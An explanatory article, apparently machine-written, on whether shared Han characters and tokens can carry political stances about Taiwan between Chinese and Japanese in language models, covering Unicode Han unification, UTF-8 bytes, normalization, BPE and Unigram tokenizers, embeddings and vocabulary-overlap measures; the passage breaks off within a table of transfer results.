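# Does the shared Han script carry political stances between Chinese and Japanese in language models?

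## The question, and the characters Chinese and Japanese share

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, usually in many languages. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, a character or some of a character's bytes. Chinese and Japanese share several thousand characters, so the same tokens can appear in both. The question is whether this overlap can carry a political stance from one language into the other. A stance here is a model's stable tendency to affirm or reject a political statement across different wordings.

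Taiwan's name, for example, is written 台湾 in both Japanese and Simplified Chinese, the written standard of mainland China and Singapore. The characters also have the same code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters. In Traditional Chinese, the standard of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, the name is written 台灣. A newspaper in Tokyo therefore spells the island's name the way a newspaper in Beijing does, not the way one in Taipei does.

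Suppose a developer trains a model on a large body of mainland Chinese text in which Taiwan is a province of the People's Republic of China (PRC). The model may then affirm that claim more readily in Japanese too, although the training text contained no Japanese. The shared spelling is one possible cause. Another is that the model learned the claim in a form not tied to any language, in which case it should also affirm the claim more readily in Korean and English. A third is that the model uses the characters as a cue to where a text comes from, and so gives a mainland Chinese answer to a sentence that looks mainland Chinese. All three are plausible, and they would call for different remedies.

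### Stance transfer and the script gap

Two quite different findings can look like evidence on this question, and it is easy to take one for the other.

Stance transfer is a change of stance in one language caused by training in another, so observing it requires comparing a model before and after the training. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) made this comparison with two multilingual models. They trained the models further on English party manifestos to shift them toward left-wing or right-wing views, then asked them to agree or disagree with political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Opinions shifted almost uniformly in all five languages. This shows stance transfer, but not whether it happened through shared spelling or shared meaning. The five languages all use the Latin alphabet and have many words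 in common, so either route would produce much the same result.

The script gap is the difference in one model's stance, with no further training, when the same Chinese statement appears in Traditional rather than Simplified characters. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) measured it on several models, including Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company NVIDIA. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature and also teaches at National Taiwan University. When asked in Simplified characters whether "Taiwan is part of the PRC" is true, Bolt answered yes with probability 0.91. The probability was 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Only three of the Chinese sentence's fourteen characters differ between the two versions (湾/灣, 华/華 and 国/國). Ko also converted the surrounding instructions between the two scripts.

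To get from single answers to a general measure, Ko pairs each statement of the PRC position with one that fits the position of the Republic of China (ROC), the state that governs Taiwan. The score of a pair is

d = P(yes | ROC statement) − P(yes | PRC statement),

with each probability averaged over three phrasings of the question. A score of +1 means that the model always affirms the ROC side and rejects the PRC side, and −1 means the reverse. The script gap is the average, over all pairs, of d in Traditional characters minus d in Simplified characters. Bolt scored +0.58 in Traditional and +0.05 in Simplified, a gap of about 0.53. Control statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no gap, so Bolt does not simply say yes more often in one script.

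Ko's conversion changes the characters but keeps the vocabulary the same, so any change in the answer must come from the characters. Ordinary Traditional and Simplified texts also differ in vocabulary. For example, the Unicode Consortium notes that Mandarin itself is called *guóyǔ* in Taiwan and *pǔtōnghuà* in the PRC.

Still, a script gap shows that a model has tied the look of Chinese text to its political content, which can happen without any stance crossing into Japanese. A stance could also spread from Chinese to Japanese in a model with no script gap. Ko tested Traditional Chinese, Simplified Chinese and English, but not Japanese.

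Comparisons between Chinese and English also cause confusion, because the Chinese has to be in either Simplified or Traditional characters, and any difference from English is shown only for the script tested. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark on Taiwan's sovereignty, used only Traditional characters. It lists this as a limitation, with the guess that Simplified prompts would draw answers closer to the PRC's position.

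### Unrelated languages with a shared script

Chinese and Japanese are unrelated languages, but they look alike on the page because Japan adopted Chinese characters. These Han characters, called *hanzi* in Chinese and *kanji* in Japanese, had to be adapted heavily. Chinese words do not inflect, so one character per syllable suits the language well. Japanese verbs and adjectives do inflect, and the Consortium calls the characters "ill suited" to Japanese. Writers in Japan solved the problem with two syllabaries, hiragana and katakana (together, kana), whose signs developed from simplified Han characters. Modern Japanese sentences mix kanji and kana. Roughly, kanji are used for nouns and verb stems, and kana for endings and particles.

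In a technical note defending Unicode's treatment of the script, Whistler (2023) compares a Japanese reader looking at a Chinese text to an English speaker looking at Tagalog, which also uses the Latin alphabet. The Japanese reader cannot read the text but will recognise many of its words, much as English speakers recognise French ones, because Japanese borrowed them from Chinese. Written Chinese was the common standard of East Asia for centuries, a role similar to Latin's in Europe.

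Korean borrowed from the same vocabulary. The word for government is *zhèngfǔ* in Mandarin, *seifu* in Japanese and *jeongbu* in Korean, and all three go back to the characters 政府. But Koreans now write it 정부, in Hangul, an alphabet whose letters combine into square syllable blocks. Modern Korean text is almost entirely in Hangul, according to the Unicode Consortium's question-and-answer page *Chinese and Japanese*. Because Korean has much of the shared vocabulary but almost none of the shared writing, it is the natural language to compare with Japanese.

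Shared characters do not always mean the same thing. In *Chinese–Japanese Machine Translation Exploiting Chinese Characters*, Chu, Nakazawa and colleagues assume that common characters have the same meaning in both languages. This is a reasonable working rule for translation software, but it has plenty of exceptions. 湯 is soup in Chinese and hot water in Japanese. 切手, written with the characters for "cut" and "hand", means a postage stamp in Japanese but looks like nonsense to a Chinese reader. Even 中国 is ambiguous in Japanese, where *Chūgoku* can mean China or a region in the west of Honshu, the main island. Core political words mostly have the same meaning in both languages, such as 民主 (democracy) and 政府 (government).

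### Two reforms of the characters

Japan simplified the characters after the Second World War. The PRC carried out its own simplification in the 1950s and 1960s. It went much further than Japan's, and as Whistler notes, Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong did not adopt its changes.

*Zipf's Law of Abbreviation in a Logographic Script* (2026), a study of stroke counts in Chinese characters, uses a frequency list of 11,991 characters in modern Chinese. About one in five of these (2,415) have a traditional counterpart with a different number of strokes. For Japan, Lunde (2026), in *Proposal to add two new provisional Unihan database properties*, lists 364 pairs of old and new forms among the characters for everyday use. The official list of everyday characters has 2,136 entries, according to *Distance maps between Japanese kanji characters based on hierarchical optimal transport* (2023), so about one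 in six has changed form, though some of the changes are tiny.

The two reforms sometimes produced the same character, because both adopted abbreviations that people already used in handwriting. In both countries, 國 became 国, 獨 became 独, 黨 became 党 and 灣 became 湾. Often only the PRC changed the character. Japan kept 統, 憲 and 門, which are now written 统, 宪 and 门 on the mainland. Sometimes the two countries simplified the same character differently. The traditional 劍 ("sword") is now 剣 in Japan and 剑 on the mainland.

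Unicode's reference database has long matched simplified characters to their traditional forms, but only for Chinese. Lunde's March 2026 proposal would add the same information for Japanese.

### What Unicode merged

For use on computers, China, Japan and Korea each published a national standard that numbered the characters used locally (GB 2312 in China, JIS X 0208 in Japan, KS C 5601 in Korea), and the same character had a different number in each. Under Han unification, Unicode gave such a character one code point, even where its usual printed shape differs between countries.

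According to the Unicode Consortium's *Han Unification History*, the work began in the United States with a database that Xerox started in 1986 and a parallel one at Apple. Together they led to a first draft in 1989. A joint research group for Chinese, Japanese and Korean then took over. It first met in Tokyo in July 1991 and finished the common list on 27 March 1992.

The group followed three rules. Characters with unrelated histories get separate code points, however similar they look. For example, 士 (soldier) and 土 (earth) are encoded separately, though they differ only in the length of a stroke. Related characters share a code point if they have the same abstract shape. ISO/IEC's *Procedure for the unification and arrangement of CJK ideographs* (2020), part of the international standard that runs in parallel with Unicode, defines this as having the same number of components in the same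 relative positions, with the same structure in each corresponding component.

The remaining rule, source separation, overrides the test of shape. If any national standard behind the list gave two forms separate codes, Unicode does too. The rule was meant to let someone convert an old Japanese file to Unicode and back without changing it. For example, JIS X 0208 has six forms of "sword". Two of them, 劒 and 劔, would probably have been merged on shape alone, but the rule kept all six separate. The research group dropped source separation in 1992 for all later additions, but the rule had already shaped the original block, which holds the common characters.

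国 and 國 show what counts as a real difference of shape. Both are a box, with 玉 inside the first and 或 inside the second. ISO/IEC illustrates the same kind of difference with 区 and 區. 国 and 國 are not on its list of pairs that have separate codes because of source separation, so the difference in components seems to be enough by itself to give them separate codes.

直 ("straight") is the opposite case. In Japanese type, an angled stroke runs down its left side and along the bottom, where mainland Chinese type has a plain horizontal. Readers notice the difference at once, but both shapes have the same Unicode code point, U+76F4, and the font determines which one appears. The same is true of the "grass" component at the top of thousands of characters, which has four strokes in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau and three elsewhere.

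Source separation also affects a political word. The second character of "communist" is 産 in Japanese and 產 in Traditional Chinese. The two differ slightly in how the strokes at the top meet, and by the test of shape they would have been merged. But a Taiwanese standard had a code for each, so ISO/IEC lists the pair among the exceptions. 共産 and 共產 are therefore different strings to a computer because of a rule about file conversion, not because of either country's reform.

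### The objections from Japan

Han unification met considerable hostility in Japan. In 1993 an industry association there published a pamphlet of the main complaints.

The most common objection was that Japanese text could appear on screen in Chinese shapes. The Unicode Consortium accepts that some of these shapes are unfamiliar to Japanese readers, but blames the font. Unicode encodes characters and fonts determine their shapes, so a Japanese reader needs a Japanese font.

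Personal names were more contentious. Some Japanese families write their name with a variant that Unicode treats as the same character as the standard form. The Consortium answers that unification did not create this problem, because the older Japanese standards had the same limits. It has also given a few variants their own code points, such as 髙 for the variant of 高, and for many others a writer can add an invisible code that selects the variant.

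Another complaint was that the project forced an essentially Japanese writing system together with a Chinese one. Whistler thinks this confuses a script with a writing system. He agrees that Japanese writing as a whole is very different from Chinese writing, but says that the kanji within it are the same script as the hanzi, and that speakers of both languages have always thought so (the word *kanji* means "Chinese characters"). On his account, the committee only avoided duplicates, just as nobody would encode the letter A four times because four older standards contained it. Japanese work also shaped the result. The early drafts were American, but they drew on rules from the Japanese standard, and the joint group checked its list against rules that Miyazawa Akira and other Japanese delegates had written.

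Another worry was that merged characters would cause confusion between languages. The Consortium replies that the Latin alphabet has always worked this way. Readers need context to tell whether *chat* is a French cat or an English conversation. The Consortium tells programmers that trying to determine whether a single character is Chinese or Japanese is "basically meaningless", and advises them to look at the whole text instead. If it contains a fair amount of kana, it is probably Japanese.

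The argument about fonts does not apply to language models, which receive code points and no shapes. The argument about confusion is much more relevant. Nothing in the two characters 台湾 marks them as Japanese or as mainland Chinese. Surrounding kana usually show that the text is Japanese, and a model can learn to tell the languages apart, but that may not be enough to keep the political associations of one language out of the other. The Consortium had no reason to consider this problem because it had human readers and spell-checkers in mind.

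### How political words fall

Unification merged the regional shapes of a character, but where a national reform replaced a character with a clearly different one, Unicode has both. Whether a Japanese word matches its Chinese counterpart therefore depends on which characters each government changed and how. Political words include examples of every possible outcome. The last column of the table gives the code points of one character that decides each case.

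| Pattern | Meaning | Japanese | Simplified | Traditional | Deciding character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese matches Simplified only | Taiwan | 台湾 | 台湾 | 台灣 | 湾 U+6E7E, 灣 U+7063 |
| | China | 中国 | 中国 | 中國 | 国 U+56FD, 國 U+570B |
| | state | 国家 | 国家 | 國家 | 国 U+56FD, 國 U+570B |
| | independence | 独立 | 独立 | 獨立 | 独 U+72EC, 獨 U+7368 |
| Japanese matches Traditional only | unification | 統一 | 统一 | 統一 | 統 U+7D71, 统 U+7EDF |
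| | constitution | 憲法 | 宪法 | 憲法 | 憲 U+61B2, 宪 U+5BAA |
| | Tiananmen | 天安門 | 天安门 | 天安門 | 門 U+9580, 门 U+95E8 |
| | territory | 領土 | 领土 | 領土 | 領 U+9818, 领 U+9886 |
| All three match | democracy | 民主 | 民主 | 民主 | none |
| | government | 政府 | 政府 | 政府 | none |
| | the people | 人民 | 人民 | 人民 | none |
| All three differ | sovereignty | 主権 | 主权 | 主權 | 権 U+6A29, 权 U+6743, 權 U+6B0A |
| | Communist Party | 共産党 | 共产党 | 共產黨 | 産 U+7523, 产 U+4EA7, 產 U+7522 |

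Whether a Japanese term matches the Simplified or the Traditional spelling follows no political pattern. "Taiwan independence" is 台湾独立 in Japanese, identical to the Simplified spelling, while "unification", the opposing position, matches the Traditional spelling. "Tiananmen" also matches the Traditional spelling, and "China" matches the Simplified. If shared tokens carry stances, Japanese should take on mainland associations for the words that match Simplified spellings and Taiwanese associations for those that match Traditional ones. Because the pattern is an accident of spelling, it is useful for an experiment.

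Taiwan's name also has a more formal Traditional spelling, 臺灣, which shares neither character with the Japanese. In a fifth possibility, not shown in the table, the two Chinese standards agree and Japanese differs. For example, "income" is 収入 in Japanese and 收入 in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese.

Chu, Nakazawa and Kurohashi (2012), in *Chinese Characters Mapping Table of Japanese, Traditional Chinese and Simplified Chinese*, sorted single characters in much the same way. They looked for each of the 6,355 kanji in JIS X 0208 in the main character sets for Traditional and Simplified Chinese. They found 3,141 in both sets, 1,847 that match Traditional only and 177 that match Simplified only. Another 550 are visual variants that match neither, and the remaining 640 lack a full counterpart in one or both sets.

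These figures are misleading for political text. Among the characters that match only one Chinese script, about ten times as many match Traditional as Simplified. But the Japanese standard inflates the Traditional count by including many old forms that modern writers rarely use, such as 劍 beside 剣. The count also gives rare and common characters the same weight. Chu and colleagues' example of the 177 characters that match only Simplified is 国, which appears in the Japanese words for China, state, parliament and United Nations.

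Some longer names don't fit any of the patterns. The People's Republic of China is 中華人民共和国 in Japanese, 中华人民共和国 in Simplified and 中華人民共和國 in Traditional. All three strings are different, but the Japanese name shares six of its seven characters with each of the Chinese ones. Whether the six matching characters matter more than the one that differs depends on how a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, divides the name.

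## How tokenizers turn shared characters into shared tokens

Before a language model processes a word such as 台湾, a tokenizer converts the characters into one or more whole numbers. Each number identifies an entry in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and the model has a row of learned values for each entry. Japanese and Chinese text use the same row only where the tokenizer produces the same string from both, which depends on how the developer built the vocabulary.

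### From characters to bytes

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, an encoding that turns each code point into one to four bytes (a byte is a number from 0 to 255). English letters take one byte, while kana and common Han characters take three. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, give the pattern of a three-byte character:

1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx

Software uses the eight fixed digits to find where a character begins, and the sixteen x's hold the code point. For example, 国 is U+56FD, which is 0101 0110 1111 1101 in binary. The first four digits go into the first byte, the next six into the second and the last six into the third. The result is 11100101 10011011 10111101, or E5 9B BD in hexadecimal. The other characters below are encoded the same way.

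| Character | Meaning | Code point | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 国 | country (Japanese, Simplified) | U+56FD | E5 9B BD |
| 國 | country (Traditional) | U+570B | E5 9C 8B |
| 湾 | bay (Japanese, Simplified) | U+6E7E | E6 B9 BE |
| 灣 | bay (Traditional) | U+7063 | E7 81 A3 |
| 火 | fire (all three) | U+706B | E7 81 AB |
| 産 | produce (Japanese) | U+7523 | E7 94 A3 |
| 產 | produce (Traditional) | U+7522 | E7 94 A2 |

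Similar bytes are a poor guide to related meanings. 国 and 國 share only their first byte, and 湾 and 灣 share none. 灣 is closer to 火 ("fire") than to its own simplified form because Unicode orders most Han characters by their main component and then by number of strokes. 灣 has 25 strokes, so it comes near the end of the characters with the "water" component, just before those with the "fire" component. 産 and 產, however, are neighbours in this order and differ only in the last byte.

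The full name 台湾 is E5 8F B0 E6 B9 BE, and 台灣 has the same first three bytes and a different second half.

### What normalization changes

Some developers standardize text before they tokenize it, but this step leaves 国 and 國 as separate characters. The usual method, a Unicode standard called NFKC, replaces characters that Unicode lists as compatibility versions of other characters. The wide letters ＰＲＣ, common in Japanese text, become PRC. Narrow katakana such as ﾀｲﾜﾝ ("Taiwan") become タイワン, and the company symbol ㈱ becomes (株). NFKC also replaces a small set of duplicate Han characters that Unicode includes only for compatibility with older standards. For example, U+FA19, an older shape of 神 ("god"), becomes the ordinary 神, U+795E.

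Unicode does not list 国 and 國 as versions of each other, so NFKC leaves both unchanged. The same is true of 湾 and 灣, and even of 産 and 產. Converting between Simplified and Traditional takes a separate program, which often has to use the whole word to choose the right character. For example, Simplified 发 can be either 發 ("send out") or 髮 ("hair") in Traditional. Apart from the rare duplicates, NFKC therefore does not change how many Han characters Chinese and Japanese share.

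Japanese developers have made different choices about normalization. The developers of Swallow, a Japanese adaptation of Meta's Llama 2, added NFKC normalization. According to *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024), this let the model use what it already knew about ordinary Latin letters and symbols. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese models trained from scratch, with normalization switched off to preserve the text exactly.

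### How byte-pair encoding makes a shared word

Splitting Chinese and Japanese text into single bytes would produce very long sequences, so tokenizers combine bytes into larger units. Most use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains. The program splits its training text into pieces, often at spaces, and breaks the pieces into bytes. It counts every pair of neighbouring units, joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs and adds the result to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer chose. To tokenize new text, it applies the same merges in the same order.

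A merge cannot cross from one piece into the next, but Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so their tokens can grow long. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the nine-character phrase 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the master") is a single token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

It takes five merges to turn the six bytes of 台湾 into one token: two for each character and one to join them. A worked example is shorter if it starts from whole characters, as Zheng and Zhou (2026) did for some of the tokenizers in *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* Suppose the training text consists of these pieces:

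- 台湾の ("Taiwan's" in Japanese), 4 times
- 台湾的 ("Taiwan's" in Simplified Chinese), 3 times
- 台灣的 ("Taiwan's" in Traditional Chinese), 2 times
- 我们 ("we" in Simplified Chinese), 5 times

The table shows how often each pair occurs at the start of each round.

| Pair | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 台 + 湾 | 7 | – | – |
| 我 + 们 | 5 | 5 | – |
| 湾 + の | 4 | – | – |
| 湾 + 的 | 3 | – | – |
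| 台 + 灣 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 灣 + 的 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 台湾 + の | – | 4 | 4 |
| 台湾 + 的 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Merge | 台湾 | 我们 | 台湾の |

The program merges 台湾 first because it counts Japanese and Simplified Chinese together. Japanese has four occurrences and Simplified Chinese has three, and neither count alone would exceed the five occurrences of 我们. After two rounds, the Japanese phrase is 台湾 + の, the Simplified one is 台湾 + 的 and the Traditional one is 台 + 灣 + 的. All three phrases contained the token 台 before the first merge. That merge gave Japanese and Simplified Chinese a shared token for the whole name, but the Traditional name no longer shares any token with theirs.

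The third merge creates a single token for the whole Japanese phrase 台湾の, while Simplified Chinese still uses 台湾 + 的. The two phrases no longer share a token, even though both contain the characters 台湾.

Real vocabularies also have tokens that run across word boundaries. Zhang, Wang and colleagues list examples such as 的游戏 ("'s game") in Google's Gemma and 届中国 in GLM-4, a Chinese model. The second comes from names such as "the tenth China Expo", where 届 counts the editions of an event and 中国 means China. When GLM-4 processes such a name, it does not use its ordinary token for China. Developers can prevent this by dividing the text into words first. The Swallow team did this with a dictionary for its Japanese vocabulary, which would keep 台湾 (Taiwan) separate from the particle の.

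Where a tokenizer splits the PRC's full name also determines which tokens Japanese shares with Chinese. If it splits the Japanese form into 中華 + 人民 + 共和国 and the Chinese forms at the same points, 中華 matches only Traditional Chinese, 共和国 matches only Simplified, and 人民 matches both. But if the vocabulary has the whole Simplified name 中华人民共和国 as one token, the Japanese name shares no tokens with it, even though six of their seven characters match.

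LLM-jp-4 uses a different method, Unigram. *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023) describes it as roughly BPE in reverse, because it begins with a very large list of candidate strings, estimates each one's probability in the training text, and repeatedly drops those that contribute least. Pooling has the same effect here, since a word that occurs in both Japanese and Chinese is more likely to stay on the list.

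### One token, one embedding

Each token has a number. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, for example, 特朗普 ("Trump") is number 161,031. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a row of values in a table. The smaller LLM-jp-4 model has 196,608 tokens with 4,096 values each, so its table holds about 805 million of the model's 8.6 billion learned values.

Training gradually changes these values to reduce the model's error in predicting text. Call the error L, the embedding of token i Eᵢ, and the input at position p in the text xₚ. Then

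∂L/∂Eᵢ = Σ ∂L/∂xₚ, summed over all positions p where token i occurs.

The correction to a token's embedding is the sum of the corrections from every place the token appears, whether the text is Chinese or Japanese. If 台湾 occurs 900 times in Chinese text and 100 times in Japanese text, 900 of the 1,000 terms in the sum come from Chinese. The two languages also share the token's row on the output side, which the model uses when scoring possible next tokens.

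Chinese and Japanese share little in how they write Trump's name. Mainland Chinese text uses 特朗普, Taiwanese media mostly write 川普, and Japanese uses katakana, トランプ. Training on mainland text about Trump therefore changes the embedding for 特朗普, which Japanese text about him hardly ever uses.

Two tokens are the same if they have the same number, and researchers can change the number without changing the spelling. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) does this with a tokenizer trained on two languages. It takes some or all of the tokens that occur in both languages and adds a fixed amount to their numbers whenever they occur in the second. Each of these strings then has two rows in the table, and training on one language no longer directly changes the other's row. Limisiewicz and colleagues built a similar tokenizer, with a separate block of the vocabulary for each language.

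A model can answer differently in Chinese and Japanese even when the two languages share a token's embedding, because each layer updates the values at every position using information from other positions. In models that write text from left to right, that information comes only from earlier positions. For example, 台湾は中国の一部です and 台湾是中国的一部分 both mean "Taiwan is part of China". If 台湾 is a separate token in both sentences and no text precedes it, the model's values for 台湾 are identical in every layer, since nothing yet distinguishes the languages. The values diverge at the next token, which is the kana は in Japanese and the verb 是 in Chinese. When the model reaches 中国 in the Japanese sentence, it can use the earlier は to treat the word as Japanese. The Japanese verb です at the end is further evidence, and in a chat, the instructions before the question often show the language too.

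Later layers can learn to give the same word different associations in Chinese and Japanese. Experiments are needed to show whether they do so for political associations. Short texts contain the fewest clues to their language. A headline such as 台湾独立 ("Taiwan independence") has no kana to show whether it is Japanese or Simplified Chinese.

### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of vocabulary overlap is the number of tokens that occur in both languages, divided by the number that occur in either. This gives a token seen once the same weight as one seen a million times. BPE also leaves behind many tokens that almost never appear in text. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of 莫名其, a token in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models. These are the first three characters of the idiom 莫名其妙 ("baffling"), and the token exists only as a step toward the full idiom. Better measures account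 for how often each token occurs.

Limisiewicz and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P(t) be the share of token t in a text in one language, Q(t) its share in the other, and M(t) the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)] + ½ Σ Q(t) log₂[Q(t)/M(t)],

where a token missing from one language adds nothing to that language's sum. The result is 0 if the languages use all tokens equally often and 1 if they have none in common, so a lower figure means more overlap.

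Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, use a frequency-weighted Jaccard overlap. If c₁(t) and c₂(t) are the counts of token t in the two languages, then

J = Σ min[c₁(t), c₂(t)] / Σ max[c₁(t), c₂(t)].

Here 1 means identical counts and 0 means nothing in common. The comparison uses samples of equal size and leaves out punctuation and mixed-language passages, which would both inflate the figure.

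As an example, take ten tokens of text in each language:

| Token | Japanese | Simplified | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 台湾 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 台灣 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 政府 (government) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| の | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 的 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

For Japanese and Simplified, 台湾 has shares of 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.2. It adds ½ × (0.3 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.5), or about 0.04, to the divergence. 政府 adds nothing because its shares are equal. の adds 0.25 and 的 adds 0.35, for a total of 0.64. The Jaccard overlap is (1 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 5 + 7), or 0.18. The other pairs follow in the same way:

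| Pair | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Weighted Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese and Simplified | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| Japanese and Traditional | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Simplified and Traditional | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Most of the token distance between Japanese and Simplified Chinese comes from the particles の and 的, which have no political content. Simplified and Traditional Chinese look almost the same by this measure, although they share no token for Taiwan. The overlap on political words is therefore more useful for studying stances than an average over the whole language.

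Shared tokens can also make up more of one language's running text than of the other's. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) measures this proportion for each language. In the example, it is 50% for the Japanese text but only 30% for the Simplified Chinese text. The paper also compares two equally large sets of shared tokens and finds that one covers much more of the text than the other.

These studies report neither of the two main measures for Chinese and Japanese. Limisiewicz and colleagues included Chinese among their twenty languages but not Japanese, and Zhang, Jencks and colleagues tested neither. Hindi and Urdu are so close that speakers can understand each other, but they use different scripts, and their overlap in ordinary spelling was near zero. Chinese and Japanese are the reverse case, since they are very different languages that share many characters. Limisiewicz and colleagues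 also found that, in six languages, a standard Unigram tokenizer produced more overlap than BPE.

### Chinese and Japanese in real vocabularies

Published counts differ a lot between model families. In the table, the figures for single characters come from Kim and Jung, and those for all Chinese tokens come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

| Vocabulary | Total size | Chinese tokens | Single Han characters | Single kana |
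|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 200,019 | over 3,500 of two or more characters | 2,527 | 153 |
| Qwen 2.5 (2024) | 151,665 | about 25,000 | 8,804 | 180 |
| Mistral NeMo (2024) | 131,072 | no count | 1,599 | 156 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | about 130,000 | about 35,000 | no count | no count |
| Gemma 1 and 2 (2024) | about 256,000 | about 21,000 | no count | no count |

Developers tend to reuse these vocabularies in later models. OpenAI was still using GPT-4o's vocabulary for GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba started from an OpenAI vocabulary and added common Chinese characters and words, for a total of about 152,000 tokens. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) lists almost the same size for Alibaba's 2025 model, Qwen3. Alibaba has since moved to a larger vocabulary, and Kim and Jung give 248,044 tokens for Qwen 3.6. *Tokka-Bench* lists 262,145 for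 Gemma 3.

Strings of Han characters in the "Chinese tokens" column may also be Japanese. For example, 台湾 and 政府 would both count as Chinese, though Japanese uses them too. None of these counts separates tokens used only in Chinese from those also used in Japanese, and that figure would matter most here.

The kana column shows that all three vocabularies have single tokens for most of the two syllabaries, so the clearest sign that a text is Japanese is available to the model even where few Han characters have tokens. A rare character without its own token is split into pieces, and it can share a piece with an unrelated character, as 灣 and 火 would share E7 81. This doesn't cause much trouble. Kim and Jung found that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits only 0.08% of the characters in Chinese, Japanese and Korean text into three or more pieces, and Qwen 2.5's only 0.52%.

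The tokenizers were also built from text with very different proportions of Chinese and Japanese. OpenAI has not published its mix, but Hayase and colleagues found a way to estimate it from the tokenizer's ordered list of merges. Each merge joins the pair that was most frequent at that step, so thousands of merges together narrow down the possible proportions of each language. Using these estimates and excluding code, Kim and Jung put Chinese at 1.2% of the text for GPT-4o's tokenizer and Japanese at 0.6%. For Mistral NeMo, a French and American model, the figures are 0.2% and 2.4%. The Han words in GPT-4o's vocabulary therefore come more from Chinese text, while those in Mistral NeMo's probably come more from Japanese text.

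For Llama 3, Meta took about 100,000 tokens from an earlier OpenAI vocabulary and added 28,000 of its own, mainly for languages other than English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, builds on the same OpenAI vocabulary. Zhang, Wang and colleagues count 43,000 Chinese tokens in Llama 3, which is almost certainly too high. The count is far larger than the number of tokens Meta added, and Hayase and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the text used to build the OpenAI vocabulary was code.

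A tokenizer can have more Chinese tokens without having more overlap with Japanese. Gubler found that Kimi K2, a 2025 Chinese model, used 42,000 different tokens on a two-megabyte sample of Chinese, with an average of about one and a half characters per token. Many of the longer tokens will be phrases that Japanese never uses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that nearly half of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens with three or more characters come from gambling, pornography and similar web pages. When they asked GPT-4o to repeat such tokens, it succeeded only 54% of the time, compared with 96% for normal Chinese tokens. They suspect that these tokens hardly appeared in the later stages of training. Having a token in the vocabulary evidently matters little if the model has not seen enough text containing it.

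Japanese developers used to leave Chinese out of their tokenizers and now include it. The tokenizer in *LLM-jp* (2024), from the same project as LLM-jp-4, combined 30,000 Japanese tokens with 20,000 for English and 10,000 for code, and had no Chinese portion. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues trained one tokenizer on text that was 68% English and code, 18% Japanese, 9% Chinese and 5% Korean. Chinese made up only half as much of the text as Japanese, but every Chinese occurrence of 台湾 or 政府 still counted toward a token that is also used for Japanese.

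Swallow is different because its developers added 11,176 Japanese tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary after Llama 2 had been trained. They set each new token's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the pieces that Llama 2 had used for the same string. A new Japanese token made of Han characters could therefore start with what Llama 2 had learned about those pieces from Chinese text.

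## The view that shared tokens carry what is learned

Training on Chinese text about Taiwan changes the embedding that a model also uses for 台湾 in Japanese. On one view, learning passes between languages mainly through such shared tokens. The model's layers also serve both languages, but without shared tokens linking Chinese and Japanese from the start, the model could learn each language from scratch and never connect the two.

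If the view is right, training on Chinese should affect Japanese more than Korean, which has much of the same vocabulary but writes it in Hangul. The evidence covers tasks, grammar and facts, not political opinions, so applying it to stances is an inference.

### Giving each language its own tokens

The most direct test is to remove the shared tokens, as Limisiewicz and colleagues did in 2023 with small models trained on six languages, including Chinese and English. They compared four tokenizers, one of which gave every language a separate block of the vocabulary. For most tasks, they froze the trained model, trained one extra layer on examples in one language and tested it in another.

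More overlap was associated with better transfer in spotting names, judging whether one sentence follows from another and finding a sentence's translation, but with worse transfer in labelling parts of speech and grammatical relations. Within a single language, separate vocabularies lowered performance only slightly. In spotting names, the model with separate vocabularies scored 69.4 out of 100, and the one with an ordinary BPE tokenizer scored 70.4.

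Judging a political statement is more like the sentence tasks than like labelling grammar, so these results mildly favour the view. But the tokenizer with the most overlap also cut text into shorter pieces (3.2 characters per token in Arabic, against 3.7 for BPE), and either difference could have affected the scores.

The experiments in *False Friends Are Not Foes* avoid this problem. The researchers cut every text in the same way and renumbered tokens to control how many the two languages shared. They trained 24 models, each on English and one other language. They then trained the models on two tasks in English and tested them in the other language. One task was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where guessing gives about 33%. The other was to answer questions about a passage. The results for Chinese were:

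| Tokens shared by English and Chinese | Correct on sentence pairs | Exact answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| All that occur in both | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| The half closest in meaning | 60.4% | 16.3% |
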